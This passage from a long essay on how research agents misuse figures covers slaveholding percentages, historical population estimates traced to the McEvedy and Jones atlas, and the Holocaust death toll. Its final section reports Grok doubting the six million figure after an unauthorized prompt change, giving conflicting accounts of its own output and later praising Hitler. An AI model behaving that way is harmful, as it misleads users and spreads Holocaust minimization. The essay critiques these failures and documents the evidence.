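| Free people in the slave states | 8,289,782 | 4.8% | What share of free people held slaves where slavery was legal? |
| All families | 5,155,608 | 7.6% | How common were slaveholding families in the whole country? |
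| Families in the slave states | 1,515,605 | 26.0% | How common were they where slavery was legal? |
| Families in the seceding states | 1,027,967 | 30.8% | How common were they in the states that formed the Confederacy? |

Two changes to the denominator raise the share about eighteenfold, from 1.4 percent to 26 percent. Leaving out the free states and territories makes the denominator 3.3 times smaller and removes only eight slaveholders, all in Kansas and Nebraska. Counting families instead of individuals makes it another 5.5 times smaller, because the average family in the slave states had about 5.5 free members.

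The label also has to match the denominator. The post said "Americans", but 1.4 percent is the share of *free* Americans, so its total leaves out nearly four million enslaved people. Including them lowers the share to 1.3 percent. The difference is small, but a reader who sees "Americans" can't tell who was left out.

The wording "white Americans" matters less here. Only about half a million free people were not white, so the denominator barely changes. The numerator includes some Black slaveholders, but in Chiswick and Robinson's sample from the 1850 census, only 20 of just over three thousand slaveholders were not white. A newer version of the claim is harder to explain. In April 2024, Snopes checked the statement that 1.6 percent of "US citizens" owned slaves. With 393,975 slaveholders, that percentage would require a population of about 24.6 million, and none of the totals in the table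 is close to that.

### Why the family share runs from 20 to over 30 percent

Published figures for the share of southern families that held slaves differ mainly because sources define "the South" differently. The share was 26 percent across all fifteen slave states but 31 percent in the eleven that seceded, because only 16 percent of families in the other four (Delaware, Kentucky, Maryland and Missouri) held slaves. Weber State University's *Selected Statistics on Slavery in the United States* states that "almost one-third" of southern families owned slaves, which fits the eleven seceding states but is too high for all fifteen.

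The method of averaging also affects the figure. Pruitt, writing for History.com, reports that an average of "more than 32 percent" of white families in the states that would soon secede owned slaves. The eleven state percentages average 32.5, but Florida had 15,090 families and Virginia had 201,523, so a simple average gives each Florida family about thirteen times as much weight as a Virginia one. Dividing total slaveholders by total families gives 30.8 percent.

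The figures at the low end are calculations that the historian Joseph Glatthaar supplied to Jacobson. He found that 4.9 percent of people, 19.9 percent of family units and 24.9 percent of households in the slaveholding states owned slaves. A household can contain more than one family, so there are fewer households than families and the household percentage is higher. The 4.9 percent must refer to free people, since including enslaved people in the total would give 3.2 percent. The 19.9 percent is harder to explain, because the census table gives 26 percent of families for the same states and Jacobson doesn't print the totals. Glatthaar must have defined a family differently or started from other data.

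The numerator also varies between sources. Both fact-checks give 7.4 percent for all American families, but the table's numbers give 7.6. Weber State uses a total of 385,000 owners, close to the one in Grooms, which would give 7.5 percent. An older count of slaveholders may therefore explain most of the gap.

All the family shares calculated from the table assume that no family had more than one slaveholder. If a widow and her son lived together and each held slaves, the calculation counts them as two slaveholding families. Chiswick and Robinson's sample offers a rough test because it shows who lived with whom. In 1850, 4.7 percent of free southerners were slaveholders and 26.6 percent lived in a slaveholder's household, or 5.7 people for every slaveholder. That is close to the average family size of 5.5, as one would expect if most of these households had only one slaveholder. But slaveholders'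 households may have been larger than average, which would hide some cases of two slaveholders in one household.

It is also easy to mistake a share of families for a share of people. Chiswick and Robinson quote a 2008 article in which Bourne wrote that "less than one-quarter of white Southerners held slaves". In their own sample, under 5 percent of free southerners held slaves. A quarter is roughly the share who *lived with* a slaveholder.

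### The case for the low figure

The 1.4 percent figure is a correct ratio of two census totals, and it measures how many free people the census listed as slaveholders. A family share attributes slaves to wives and children who had no legal title to them, and it depends on an assumption about who lived together. Counting individuals is therefore the right way to measure how many people had legal control of slaves.

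But the denominator includes many people who were very unlikely to be slaveholders. Almost 19 million of the 27 million free people lived outside the slave states, nearly all of them in places where slavery was illegal. Millions more were children. Married women were also unlikely to be counted as slaveholders because the law generally gave a wife's property to her husband, and about 90 percent of slaveholders in 1850 were men. If every family of five in a country owned a car registered to one parent, the same method would count only 20 percent of people as car owners.

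The share of southern white males who held slaves rose steeply with age. Hacker and colleagues estimated it by matching slaveholders to the free population of 1860 and using a statistical model to fill in those they couldn't match. Under 1 percent held slaves at ages 15 to 19, compared with 20.2 percent at 40 to 44 and 31.8 percent at 50 to 74. Many young men who held no slaves in 1860 could therefore expect to hold some later.

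A related claim about soldiers has the same problem. *Ninety-eight percent of Texas Confederate soldiers never owned a slave* (Hall, 2011) takes its title from a Texas Senate resolution. Even if the 98 percent figure were accurate, it would be a poor measure of the soldiers' ties to slavery, because most soldiers are young and many of these men had slaveholding fathers. Across Texas, 28 percent of families held slaves.

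The denominator should therefore fit the argument. The viral post and Michaels both used a low share to suggest that few white people took part in slavery. Testing that claim requires counting only people who could have taken part, so the share of slave-state families that owned slaves is the better measure. It still leaves out people who rented slaves, traded with slaveholders or voted to protect them.

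### Corrections that used the wrong total

People who corrected the 1.4 percent made similar mistakes. Brown (2020), in *Fact Check*, quotes a post by the economist William Darity saying that 1 percent of white southern families owned 200 or more people. The Black Wall Street Times repeated the claim in its reply to Michaels. One percent of the families in the slave states is about 15,000. With 200 slaves each, they would have held three million people, three-quarters of everyone enslaved in the country. But Chiswick and Robinson found that in 1850 less than a tenth of enslaved people lived in holdings of more than 100. Darity's 1 percent probably began as a share of *slaveholders*. According to RootsWeb, fewer than 1 percent of slaveholders had 200 or more slaves.

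The Root's *Real Truth and Lies About Slavery You Must Know* cites the unexplained 1.6 percent in response to Michaels and adds that 18 percent of the population was enslaved. That was the share in 1790, and by 1860 it had fallen to 12.6 percent. The article also reports that 32 percent of white Americans in some Confederate states had slaves, but that figure is an average share of families, not a share of people.

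*“Less Than 2% Owned Slaves”?* (Lamback, 2025) reports the journalist Nikole Hannah-Jones's point that numbers can be "technically true" and still deceive. The article then states that 63 percent of US presidents were enslavers. Historians usually count twelve, which is 27 percent of the 45 men who have held the office. The 63 percent must refer to a group of early presidents that the sentence doesn't mention.

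Snopes makes a smaller error in counting 20 of 35 states as free. At the time of the census, there were 33 states, and 18 of them were free. The error doesn't affect Snopes's argument, but an agent could easily copy the count into a report about something else.

### Why a simple checker would pass it

Suppose an agent writes that only 1.4 percent of Americans owned slaves and cites Snopes. A checker that only looks for the number on the cited page will pass the sentence, even though Snopes quotes the claim in order to dispute it. If the agent cites the census table instead, the checker will find the counts of slaveholders (393,975) and free people (27,233,198), and dividing the first by the second will confirm the percentage. None of these checks establishes whether all free people are the right comparison for the report's point.

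The same checker might well reject the more informative 26 percent. Neither fact-check gives that figure for the slave states as a whole, and a writer has to add up fifteen rows of the census table to get it.

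## Country populations for two thousand years: guesses used as data

The disputes over slaveholders at least started from a census. Most countries had no census for most of the past two thousand years, because modern censuses began in the late eighteenth century and became common only in the nineteenth. Yet an agent that needs the population of Burma in 1400 or Nigeria in 1500 can find a figure in a free download. Many of these figures originally come from the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978.

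McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers. The book has a graph for each country or region, with the population marked every century or half-century, in some cases from 400 BC. The twentieth-century figures come from censuses. Earlier compilers had mostly estimated the populations of continents and large regions, but McEvedy and Jones usually gave figures for the territories of modern states. This suited economists who wanted to compare countries over many centuries.

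The economic historian Timothy Guinnane kept seeing such numbers in economics papers and was baffled, because he knew of no records that could supply them. *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane 2021) traces them to the atlas and explains what is wrong with using it. The *Journal of Economic History* published the article in 2023.

### From the atlas to the download

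Angus Maddison, an economist who compiled national incomes and populations back to the year 1, took many figures from the atlas. For 1500 onwards he relied mainly on studies of individual countries and used the atlas to fill gaps, but for earlier years he used it "extensively". By Guinnane's count, he changed 23 percent of the atlas's figures for the year 1000 and 40 percent of those for 1500. He doubled its estimate of Peru's population in 1000. His successors still extend the series. *Maddison Project Database 2023* (Bolt and van Zanden, 2024) covers 169 countries, with data from 1 AD to 2022.

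Dutch researchers built HYDE, the History Database of the Global Environment, which climate scientists use to model past land use. Its population figures for years before 1950 came "largely" from the atlas, Maddison and a book by the demographer Massimo Livi-Bacci, supplemented by provincial figures and many national sources, according to *Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene* (Klein Goldewijk, Beusen and colleagues, 2017). Newberry (2023) compared six long-run datasets in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* and found HYDE essentially identical to the atlas, apart from better recent data and some regional estimates that he could not identify.

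Our World in Data's *Population* (2024), a page on a website of data about global problems, takes its figures from HYDE for years before 1800, from the Swedish foundation Gapminder for 1800 to 1949, and from the United Nations after that. Gapminder's country figures come mainly from Maddison, though Our World in Data notes that they include newer estimates for Africa from 1850 and Latin America from 1500. The website now uses a later version of HYDE but still cites the paper about the old one. Its figures before 1800 therefore probably still rely heavily on the atlas, but the page doesn't show how much.

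An agent that finds similar populations for 1500 in HYDE, Maddison and Our World in Data may have found the same guess three times. According to Newberry, the McEvedy and Jones atlas in turn relied heavily on estimates that were already decades old. Caldwell and Schindlmayr (2002), in *Historical Population Estimates*, trace the wider agreement on world population figures from 1650 onward to Walter Willcox, who was keen to show that European expansion had made population grow worldwide. They think this probably made him too ready to accept estimates with little evidence behind them.

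### Guesses, and guesses about the economy

McEvedy and Jones wrote that for the Maghreb, in north-west Africa, there was "really nothing on which to base any calculations" before the nineteenth century, but they gave figures anyway. For Burma, they had a publication based on a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871. Their Burmese series starts in 400 BC, nearly 2,200 years before the house count.

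Guinnane identifies four ways they filled such gaps: working backward from the first census, assuming steady growth, giving similar countries the same growth rate, or judging how many people an economy could have supported. Working backward can give good results where records of births and deaths survive, as they do for England from 1541. Without them, it is extrapolation, much like Voigt's from the files of one town.

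Guinnane cites suspiciously round changes as evidence that McEvedy and Jones often chose a growth rate first and calculated the population from it. Between the years 1 and 1000, the listed population exactly doubled in 35 percent of the 82 countries with figures. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because McEvedy and Jones rounded populations under a million to the nearest 100,000, so a country listed at 100,000 could only stay level, double, triple and so on. More than half the countries in the data for the year 1000 had under a million people.

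Their own explanation is better evidence. They argued that because population doubled in most European countries between 1000 and 1300, it had probably doubled in the others too. They also estimated that the populations of China and European Russia both grew by a third in the fifteenth century, and China's was far too large for rounding to produce that match.

Estimating population from the economy can also make later research circular. Economists often use population to measure how productive a society was before industrialization, since a society that grew more food could feed more people. But McEvedy and Jones based Poland's population before the fourteenth century on "general ideas about likely densities". If they thought Polish farming was poor, they would have entered a small population, and an economist using that figure would conclude that Polish farming was poor. Guinnane told Long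 Now, a foundation that promotes long-term thinking, that "all you get back from the econometric model is the assumption" behind the population figure.

Maddison's choice of sources made this worse for Africa. He preferred the atlas's African figures to older ones because McEvedy and Jones had "assumed a more dynamic growth process". He was agreeing with their view of the African economy, for which none of the three offered independent evidence.

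The atlas is also out of date. In 1981 the historians E. A. Wrigley and Roger Schofield reconstructed England's population from estimates of births, deaths and migration. Guinnane compares the annual growth rates for England and Wales:

| Period | McEvedy and Jones | Wrigley and Schofield |
|---|---|---|
| 1600–1650 | 0.32% | 0.50% |
| 1650–1700 | 0.26% | −0.07% |
| 1700–1750 | 0.10% | 0.26% |

McEvedy and Jones missed half a century in which England's population shrank slightly. But over the whole period from 1600 to 1750, their rates compound to growth of 40 percent, and the newer rates to 41 percent. The atlas is accurate enough to compare 1600 with 1750, but not to show when the growth happened. It may not be as accurate for Burma, because few countries have records as good as England's.

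### How rounding moves growth into the wrong century

McEvedy and Jones rounded populations between one and ten million to the nearest 250,000. In an invented country, this is what their rule would do:

| Year | True population | Rounded population | True growth since previous date | Growth in the rounded series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 1,130,000 | 1,250,000 | – | – |
| 1600 | 1,370,000 | 1,250,000 | 21% | 0% |
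| 1700 | 1,380,000 | 1,500,000 | 1% | 20% |

The rounded series shows a stable population in the sixteenth century and rapid growth in the seventeenth, but the reverse happened. If farmers there adopted a new crop in 1600, a researcher using the rounded figures would see growth begin just afterwards and might attribute it to the crop.

Guinnane takes an example from the atlas, which puts Portugal's population at 900,000 in 1400 and 1.25 million in 1500, an increase of 39 percent. Before rounding, the first figure could have been anything from 850,000 to 950,000 and the second anything from 1.125 to 1.375 million. He concludes that the increase could have been as small as 19 percent or as large as 58 percent. The correct limits are 18 and 62 percent. He seems to have divided both the smallest and the largest increase by the published 900,000, instead of dividing the smallest by 950,000 and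 the largest by 850,000.

Economists often assume that the errors in their data are "classical", meaning unrelated to the true values. If a study is trying to explain population, such errors make the result less precise but don't bias it. When population is one of the possible causes, they make its effect look smaller than it is. For example, one study of early modern wars found that the relative populations of the two sides had almost no effect on who won battles. Guinnane points out that poor population figures could produce this result by themselves.

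The errors in the atlas aren't classical, so researchers can't rely on either rule. The rounding error can reach 50,000 for a country of under a million people and 2.5 million for one of several hundred million. To test whether this matters, Guinnane ran a thousand simulations of the unrounded populations for each of several dates. When he assumed that every rounding error was equally likely, he found a detectable correlation between the error and the true population in 72 percent of the runs for the year 1000 and 87 percent for 1800. A study using such data could overstate or understate an effect, and researchers would have no simple way to tell which.

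Rounding is probably not the largest of the atlas's errors, though it is the easiest to study because McEvedy and Jones printed their rounding rules. They also gave Afghanistan half of Iran's population at every date before 1900. Any error in Iran's figures is therefore repeated in Afghanistan's, but a statistical program treats the two as separate observations.

### Twelve African regions become 52 countries

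McEvedy and Jones divided Africa into 12 regions and didn't estimate national populations for most of it. In a 2008 study of the slave trade, the economist Nathan Nunn split up these regions to get population figures for 52 African countries.

Nunn assumed that each country had the same share of its region's population in earlier centuries as in 1950. The economists Quamrul Ashraf and Oded Galor assumed instead that all the countries in a region were equally densely populated. The two approaches can give very different answers. A later study by Nunn and Nancy Qian seems to use Nunn's approach. Compared with its figures for 1500, Ashraf and Galor's are about a fifth as large for Malawi and nearly three times as large for Côte d'Ivoire. Under either approach, every country in a region grows at the same rate, so splitting the region into countries adds rows to the dataset but no information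 about growth.

Guinnane tested both approaches on American states, whose populations are known. He grouped the 50 states into four regions and tried to recover each state's population in 1900. His estimate for the median state was 20 percent too low when he used the states' 1970 shares of their region's population, and 44 percent too low when he assumed equal density within each region. The first approach fails because shares change over time. For example, California had 34 percent of the West's population in 1900 and 57 percent in 1970. The African studies projected shares back over several centuries, while Guinnane's test covered 70 years.

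Guinnane also reran Nunn and Qian's study, which had found that the potato raised population in the Old World after 1750. When he removed the African countries that had been split from regions, the effect was no longer statistically significant, and he concludes that the result depends on them. But the estimated effect fell only from 0.0325 to 0.0296, and it lost significance mainly because the smaller dataset made the estimate less precise. When he removed the split countries on every continent, the effect rose to 0.0575 and was significant again. The finding is sensitive to how researchers handle these countries, but the rerun doesn't show that the potato had no effect.

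### The case for using the series

It is unfair to blame McEvedy and Jones for how others used their book. They wrote that "we haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often", and they predicted that academics would find the book irritating. Newberry found that they based their estimate of world population before 10,000 BC partly on the density of present-day gorillas.

Economists who use the atlas mostly argue that nothing better exists. Ashraf and Galor called the atlas and Maddison's data "unparalleled" for comparing countries over two thousand years, and noted that researchers widely regarded them as standard. Guinnane replies that this doesn't show that the data meet any particular standard of accuracy. He also thinks accepting weak data discourages the archival work that would improve them. Newberry considers the quality of all long-run estimates of world population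 "surprisingly poor", but still recommends HYDE as the best of the six he compared.

Klein Goldewijk and colleagues admit that scholars dispute some of their population sources and that the estimates in those sources are probably too low. They advise caution with figures from before 1500, but defend the data as acceptable for estimating land use because the growth rates look plausible. This is a weak test because McEvedy and Jones often assumed the growth rates.

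HYDE gives uncertainty ranges of plus or minus 25 percent for 1700 and 75 percent for the year 1. Klein Goldewijk and colleagues infer that the uncertainty for the past 300 years is fairly small because published estimates lie close together. But McEvedy and Jones acknowledged that their world totals agreed with earlier ones largely because of how they had built them, and later compilers copied their totals. The agreement is partly a result of circular reporting, so HYDE's ranges may be too narrow.

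The series are still useful for broad questions. Guinnane accepts one study that cited the atlas to show that population grew very slowly for most of history, and another that used it to show that China and Europe had similar populations in the late eighteenth century. He has little objection to the figures from 1900 on, which come mostly from censuses. Other economists combined the estimates for 1500 into 11 large regions because they considered the national figures too unreliable. An agent could reasonably cite HYDE to show that world population rose sharply after 1700, but not to show whether Kenya had more people than Uganda in 1600. McEvedy and Jones gave those two countries identical populations until 1800.

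### Australia in 1788, and what a table leaves out

Many specialists' estimates of Australia's Aboriginal population in 1788, when British settlement began, fall between 300,000 and 1.5 million, a fivefold range. More recent modelling, based partly on how many people the land could support, gives a higher median of about 2.5 million.

Caldwell, Missingham and Marck (2001), in *The Population of Oceania in the Second Millennium*, describe the margin for error as "huge" and mention the fivefold spread. Their table, however, gives Australia 750,000 people in every century from 1000 to 1700. They chose one estimate for the time of European contact and assumed that the population had been stable before then. Someone who saw only the table could report as a finding that Australia's population did not change for 700 years.

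Other rows contain assumptions that are harder to spot. Melanesia's population grows from 564,000 to 592,000, 621,000 and then 652,000, about 5 percent every century until 1700. Polynesia's grows by about 10 percent. The 1700 figure for Micronesia, 165,950, looks like a count but is a sum of estimates for seven island groups. For Oceania in the year 1000, the table lists 1,478,000 people, while the text suggests a range of 750,000 to 3 million.

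The table lists Australia's population as 750,000 in 1300 and 8,295,000 in 1950, in the same row and format. The 1300 figure is an estimate projected back almost five centuries, while the 1950 figure comes from the United Nations and is for a country with regular censuses. An agent that reads only the table can't tell which numbers came from counts, or how far an estimate might be off. *The Population of the Americas in 1492 is Disputed* (2025), a post by the historian Sean Manning on Book and Sword, uses the term "decorative statistics" for estimates built by long chains of reasoning from doubtful premises.

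It is easy to lose the compilers' caveats when downloading a table. Our World in Data documents its sources well and lists the one used for each country and year. But the data file and its documentation have separate web addresses, and the sample commands for Excel and Stata fetch only the data. An agent that calculated a country's growth from 1790 to 1810 using only the data file would have no record that the source changes from HYDE to Gapminder in 1800. Part of the calculated growth might come from a difference between the two sources' estimates. Gapminder adjusted its figures for the years around 1950 to remove jumps where its own sources met, so a reader may see no break there.

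The data file also has no note that the series use today's borders. An agent might look up the number of Jews in the German Empire in 1900 and divide it by the population listed for Germany that year. The Empire included land that now belongs to Poland and France, so the share would be too high.

Some datasets give much finer detail than their sources can support. HYDE spreads its population estimates over a grid whose squares cover about 85 square kilometres at the equator, so a user can look up the population of one small patch of West Africa in the year 1000. The grid suits models of land use over large areas, but no one has evidence for the figures in individual squares.

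DataHub, a site that hosts free datasets, has a small table called *Global Historical Population*. McEvedy and Jones's atlas is one of several columns of world population estimates in the table, all described as "Number of people in millions". An agent might well choose the column headed "Average" as the safest figure. If that column is a plain mean of the others, it counts the atlas at least twice, because the economist Michael Kremer, who has his own column, took most of his figures from the atlas.

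## Grok and the six million: doubting a figure that is well documented

A research agent that has learned to distrust old numbers can make the opposite mistake and doubt a figure that the evidence supports. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, doubted one such figure, the six million Jews whom Nazi Germany and its allies murdered in the Holocaust.

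On Thursday 15 May, a user asked Grok how many Jews the Nazis had killed. Grok replied that records "often cited by mainstream sources" put the number at around six million, but that it was "skeptical of these figures without primary evidence" because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". TechCrunch's *Grok says it’s ‘skeptical’ about Holocaust death toll, then blames ‘programming error’* (2025) also quotes the end of the reply, where Grok called the scale of the tragedy "undeniable" and condemned the genocide. Grok offered no lower number. But Holocaust deniers often claim that the toll was inflated for political ends, and the US State Department's definition of denial includes "gross minimization" of the number of victims.

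### An explanation that came from the chatbot

The next day Grok posted that an "unauthorized change" had caused the reply and that xAI had blamed a rogue employee. In a narrower statement, quoted in Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, xAI said that an unauthorized modification to Grok's prompt (the standing instructions placed ahead of a user's message) early on 14 May had directed the chatbot to give "a specific response on a political topic". The topic was the false claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa, which Grok had been bringing up in unrelated conversations. Neither xAI nor Musk answered questions for The Guardian's *Musk’s AI bot Grok blames ‘programming error’ for its Holocaust denial* (2025). On 19 May, The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) noted that xAI had not clarified whether the Holocaust reply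 had the same cause.

The altered prompt may well have caused the Holocaust reply. The Independent printed part of that prompt as Grok had recited it, including calls for "more primary data" and for "remaining skeptical of mainstream narratives". The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued that somebody had written these instructions for questions about South Africa but got the opening words wrong, so that they applied to every topic. The recited wording is close to that of the Holocaust reply, but Grok produced both texts, and a model can invent a prompt when users ask to see one. xAI's regular prompt could also have caused the reply, since the version the company published afterwards included instructions to be "extremely skeptical" and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media".

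Futurism (2025) quotes a conflicting account from Grok, in which the reply had been "nuanced, not skeptical". A chatbot's explanation of its own output is unreliable, so neither account is good evidence. Yet the article *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* attributes the first account to "the company". A July 2025 letter from a US Senate task force, published by Senator Hickenlooper's office as *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), also attributes it to xAI. An agent could therefore cite an official letter for an explanation that seems to have started with the chatbot.

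By Sunday 18 May, Grok was again giving the figure as six million and citing "extensive historical evidence". In July it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI then removed an instruction from the prompt. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" (PolitiFact, 2025).

French prosecutors were meanwhile investigating X over its algorithms and data handling. When police searched the company's Paris office in February 2026, the inquiry also covered Holocaust denial by Grok, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026), which retells a Deutsche Welle report. Investigating judges took over the case in May 2026 after Musk failed to appear for questioning, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into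 Elon Musk and X* (2026). Musk had earlier called the investigation "politically motivated". Neither report links the case specifically to the May 2025 reply.

### What the killers wrote down

The perpetrators themselves wrote much of the primary evidence for the death toll. One of the shortest documents is a radio message that the SS officer Hermann Höfle sent from Lublin, in occupied Poland, on 11 January 1943. British codebreakers intercepted it but apparently missed its significance, perhaps because it identified the camps only by their initials. The British government began releasing the codebreakers' files in 1997, and *A New Document on the Deportation and Murder of Jews* (Witte and Tyas, 2001) explained that Höfle was reporting how many Jews had arrived at Majdanek, Belzec, Sobibor and Treblinka by the end of 1942. The last three were extermination camps, where guards killed almost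 everyone soon after arrival.

The intercepted text mistakenly gives 71,355 for Treblinka. With that number, the four camps add up to 631,966, about half of the message's total of 1,274,166. Subtracting the other three camps from the total leaves 713,555, which differs from 71,355 only by an additional 5.

Before anyone knew of the telegram, the historians Wolfgang Scheffler and Yitzhak Arad had estimated the same quantities from deportations out of individual towns:

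| Camp | Höfle telegram, to end of 1942 | Earlier estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belzec | 434,508 | 441,442 (Scheffler) | 1.6% |
| Sobibor | 101,370 | 102,577 (Scheffler) | 1.2% |
| Treblinka | 713,555 (corrected) | 730,500 (Arad) | 2.4% |

These estimates came closest. For Belzec, other historians had proposed figures from 480,000 to possibly a million, and Witte himself had co-written an estimate of 480,000 to 540,000 in the same year. The telegram therefore corrected most historians' figures but confirmed their general picture.

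A much smaller number may be the more convincing match. Höfle reported 515 arrivals at Sobibor in the last two weeks of 1942. Scheffler had found one deportation to Sobibor in that period, from Staw. A survivor, who could not have known the number Höfle sent to his superiors, remembered about 600 people setting out on foot and in carts, with many escaping on the way.

For 1943, historians have to use deportation records. Sobibor Interviews, a website of survivors' testimony, gives Jules Schelvis's count of 34,313 people from the Netherlands and 34,482 from elsewhere. Adding Höfle's 101,370 gives 170,165. This sum treats every arrival as a death, although Witte and Tyas mention that guards sent some of the 1943 arrivals on to labour camps. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *How Many People did the Nazis Murder?* puts Sobibor's death toll at "at least 167,000".

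In March 1943 the SS's chief statistician also finished a wider summary, a secret report for its head, Heinrich Himmler. *Statistical Report on the “Final Solution,” known as the Korherr Report* (Korherr, 1943) listed 1,873,549 Jews "evacuated" by the end of 1942 and another 633,300 in Soviet territory, or about 2.5 million in all. Not all of them were dead, since the total includes 87,193 people whom the Germans sent to the Theresienstadt ghetto, where 49,392 were still alive at the start of 1943.

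Korherr's figure for the camps in the General Government, the part of Poland where Höfle worked, is 1,274,166, which matches the telegram exactly. Korherr began work in Adolf Eichmann's office a week after Höfle had radioed Eichmann, and Witte and Tyas conclude that Korherr used Höfle's numbers instead of making a second count.

The match does help to show that the documents are genuine. Korherr's report was already among the Nuremberg trial documents while the telegram was still in a closed British archive. Anyone forging the report would have had to match a seven-digit number in a secret file by chance. The historian Gerald Reitlinger, quoted in Holocaust Controversies' *Richard I didn't know Korherr* (2007), considered the report "of inestimable value in dealing with debatable figures".

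Korherr's wording is less reliable than his arithmetic. Himmler objected to "special treatment", an SS term for killing, and dictated a replacement in which the victims had "passed through" the camps on their way to "the Russian East". Korherr made the change but missed one instance, so "special treatment" still appears beside the grand total. An agent that read the table literally would wrongly report that 1.27 million people had migrated to Russia, and would cite a primary source for the claim.

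In the Soviet Union the Germans killed mainly by shooting. Mobile units called Einsatzgruppen followed the army in June 1941 and reported regularly to Berlin by radio and letter. American soldiers found the reports at Gestapo headquarters after the war, and prosecutors used them to try the units' commanders. *The Jäger Report* (Jäger, 1941) tallies the victims of one subunit, Einsatzkommando 3, mostly in Lithuania. The monthly total rose from 4,400 in July 1941 to 47,906 in August, when the unit began shooting children as well as adults.

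Jäger reported a total of 137,346 people killed, nearly all of them Jews. The introduction to one online copy, *The Jager Report*, attributes this number to "one Einsatzgruppe", a much larger formation than Jäger's unit, so an agent repeating that label would badly understate what a whole Einsatzgruppe did. Jäger added that about 35,000 Jews remained alive as workers and their families. The two numbers add up to about 172,000, close to the 175,000 Jews whom Korherr listed for Lithuania in 1937. The match is partly a coincidence, because Vilnius, with its large Jewish community, belonged to Poland in 1937, and Jäger also counted killings in Latvia.

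### Counting the missing

Historians can also estimate the toll without using the killers' records. They start with the Jewish population before the war and subtract the survivors and the people who had emigrated or fled. The prewar figure comes largely from ordinary censuses, such as the Polish one that found 3,113,933 Jews around 1930, years before Höfle and Jäger made their reports.

The web page *Numbers of Gassed Victims* has one such calculation. It lists losses for 17 countries, subtracts 308,000 "dispersed refugees", and gives a total of 5,721,500 deaths. The subtraction matters because the country rows probably count missing people, not deaths. If Poland's row of 3,271,000 counted only deaths, almost none of the 3.3 million Jews whom Korherr recorded there in 1937 would have survived. An agent that copied only this row would overstate the Polish death toll. The page's title would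 also mislead it, because the total covers every cause of death and gas killed fewer than half of the victims.

Changing borders make such tables hard to compare. Korherr's list gives Hungary 444,567 Jews in 1930 and 750,000 in 1940, mostly because Hungary had annexed land from its neighbours. Romania's figure falls from 984,213 to 302,000 over about the same period, partly because it had lost land. A family from northern Transylvania could appear as Romanian in one table and Hungarian in another, so adding Romania's losses from the first to Hungary's from the second would count that family twice.

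In his own 1943 calculation, Korherr estimated that Europe's Jewish population was more than 10 million in 1937 and had fallen by about 4 million by the start of 1943, partly through emigration. He warned that his figures included only part of the deaths among Soviet Jews. The war in Europe continued for more than two years after that, and the Germans deported most of the Jews of Hungary in that time.

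### Why the totals run from 5.1 to six million

The museum's breakdown by method is the easiest way to see where the uncertainty lies:

| How the victims died | Number |
|---|---|
| At the five killing centres | about 2.7 million |
| In mass shootings and related massacres | about 2 million |
| In ghettos, labour camps and concentration camps | 800,000 to 1 million |
| In other acts of violence | at least 250,000 |

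The rows add up to between 5.75 and 5.95 million, and the last one is a minimum, so "six million" is a rounded total. The historian Raul Hilberg arrived at 5.1 million in *The Destruction of the European Jews*. He attributed about 1.4 million deaths to shootings, 600,000 fewer than the museum does, which accounts for about two-thirds of the gap between them. Reitlinger's 1953 history gave a still lower estimate of 4.2 to 4.6 million, when western historians could see little of the evidence in eastern Europe.

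Shootings are harder to count than deportations because they happened in more than 1,500 places, often without transport or camp records as a second source. Höfle's numbers leave out people shot while the SS was clearing the ghettos, perhaps tens of thousands. About Holocaust's *How do we know how many Jews died in the Holocaust* notes that the Germans compiled no statistics of murdered Jews for the last year and a half of the war and destroyed many camp files, though some evidence survived because they had made several copies.

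Estimates differ even for the killing centres. The museum gives about 925,000 victims for Treblinka, close to a total from Scheffler that Witte and Tyas call "evidently too high". Arad's figure is about 763,000 up to the end of April 1943. A difference of 160,000 is large for one camp, but it would change the overall total by less than 3 percent.

The Jewish Virtual Library's *Estimated Number of Jews Killed in the Final Solution* compares the museum's country figures with those of Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, and notes that the average of the two totals is six million. The arithmetic is correct, but historians reached the figure by adding up deaths and by comparing populations. An agent could easily mistake the averaging for the origin of the number, as if historians had split the difference the way the gambling committee did.

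### Doubt after a search

Asking for primary evidence is normally a good habit. It revealed the thirty files behind Voigt's estimate and traced the "1917 census" of Baghdad to a yearbook nobody has identified. But Grok mentioned no record it had looked for and failed to find. It treated the lack of evidence in its own reply as a reason to doubt the figure.

If "primary evidence" meant one document stating the total, it could not exist, because no German office knew of every death and Germany's allies did some of the killing. The museum describes hundreds of thousands of pages of German documents, none of which accounts for everyone. An earlier version of its page, *Documenting Numbers of Victims of the Holocaust and Nazi Persecution*, notes that no master list of the victims exists anywhere. By the same test, historians would have to reject the death tolls of most wars and famines.

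The better test is whether records made by different people for different purposes lead to similar results. Any one of them could be wrong. Jäger had a motive to exaggerate, because he was reporting the killings to his superiors as a success. But for the total to be too high by millions, the killers would have had to inflate their reports, and either the pre-war censuses would have had to overcount Jews or the post-war surveys would have had to miss millions of living people. These errors would also have had to be similar in size.

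This argument depends on the records being independent, so an agent has to check that they are, either by reading them or by using a formula that discounts related sources. Höfle and Korherr are one example of related sources. Another is GHDI's *Jewish Victims of the Holocaust by Country*, a map in a scholarly document collection. It uses updated figures from the museum, so the map and the museum's page can't count as two confirmations.

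Grok's follow-up post mentioned "academic debate on exact figures", which The Guardian called misleading. Historians do disagree about the number of people shot and about Treblinka. An agent can report that disagreement by giving the range and naming the uncertain part, but it shouldn't use a dispute over whether the total was 5.1 million or six million to suggest that the order of magnitude is in doubt.

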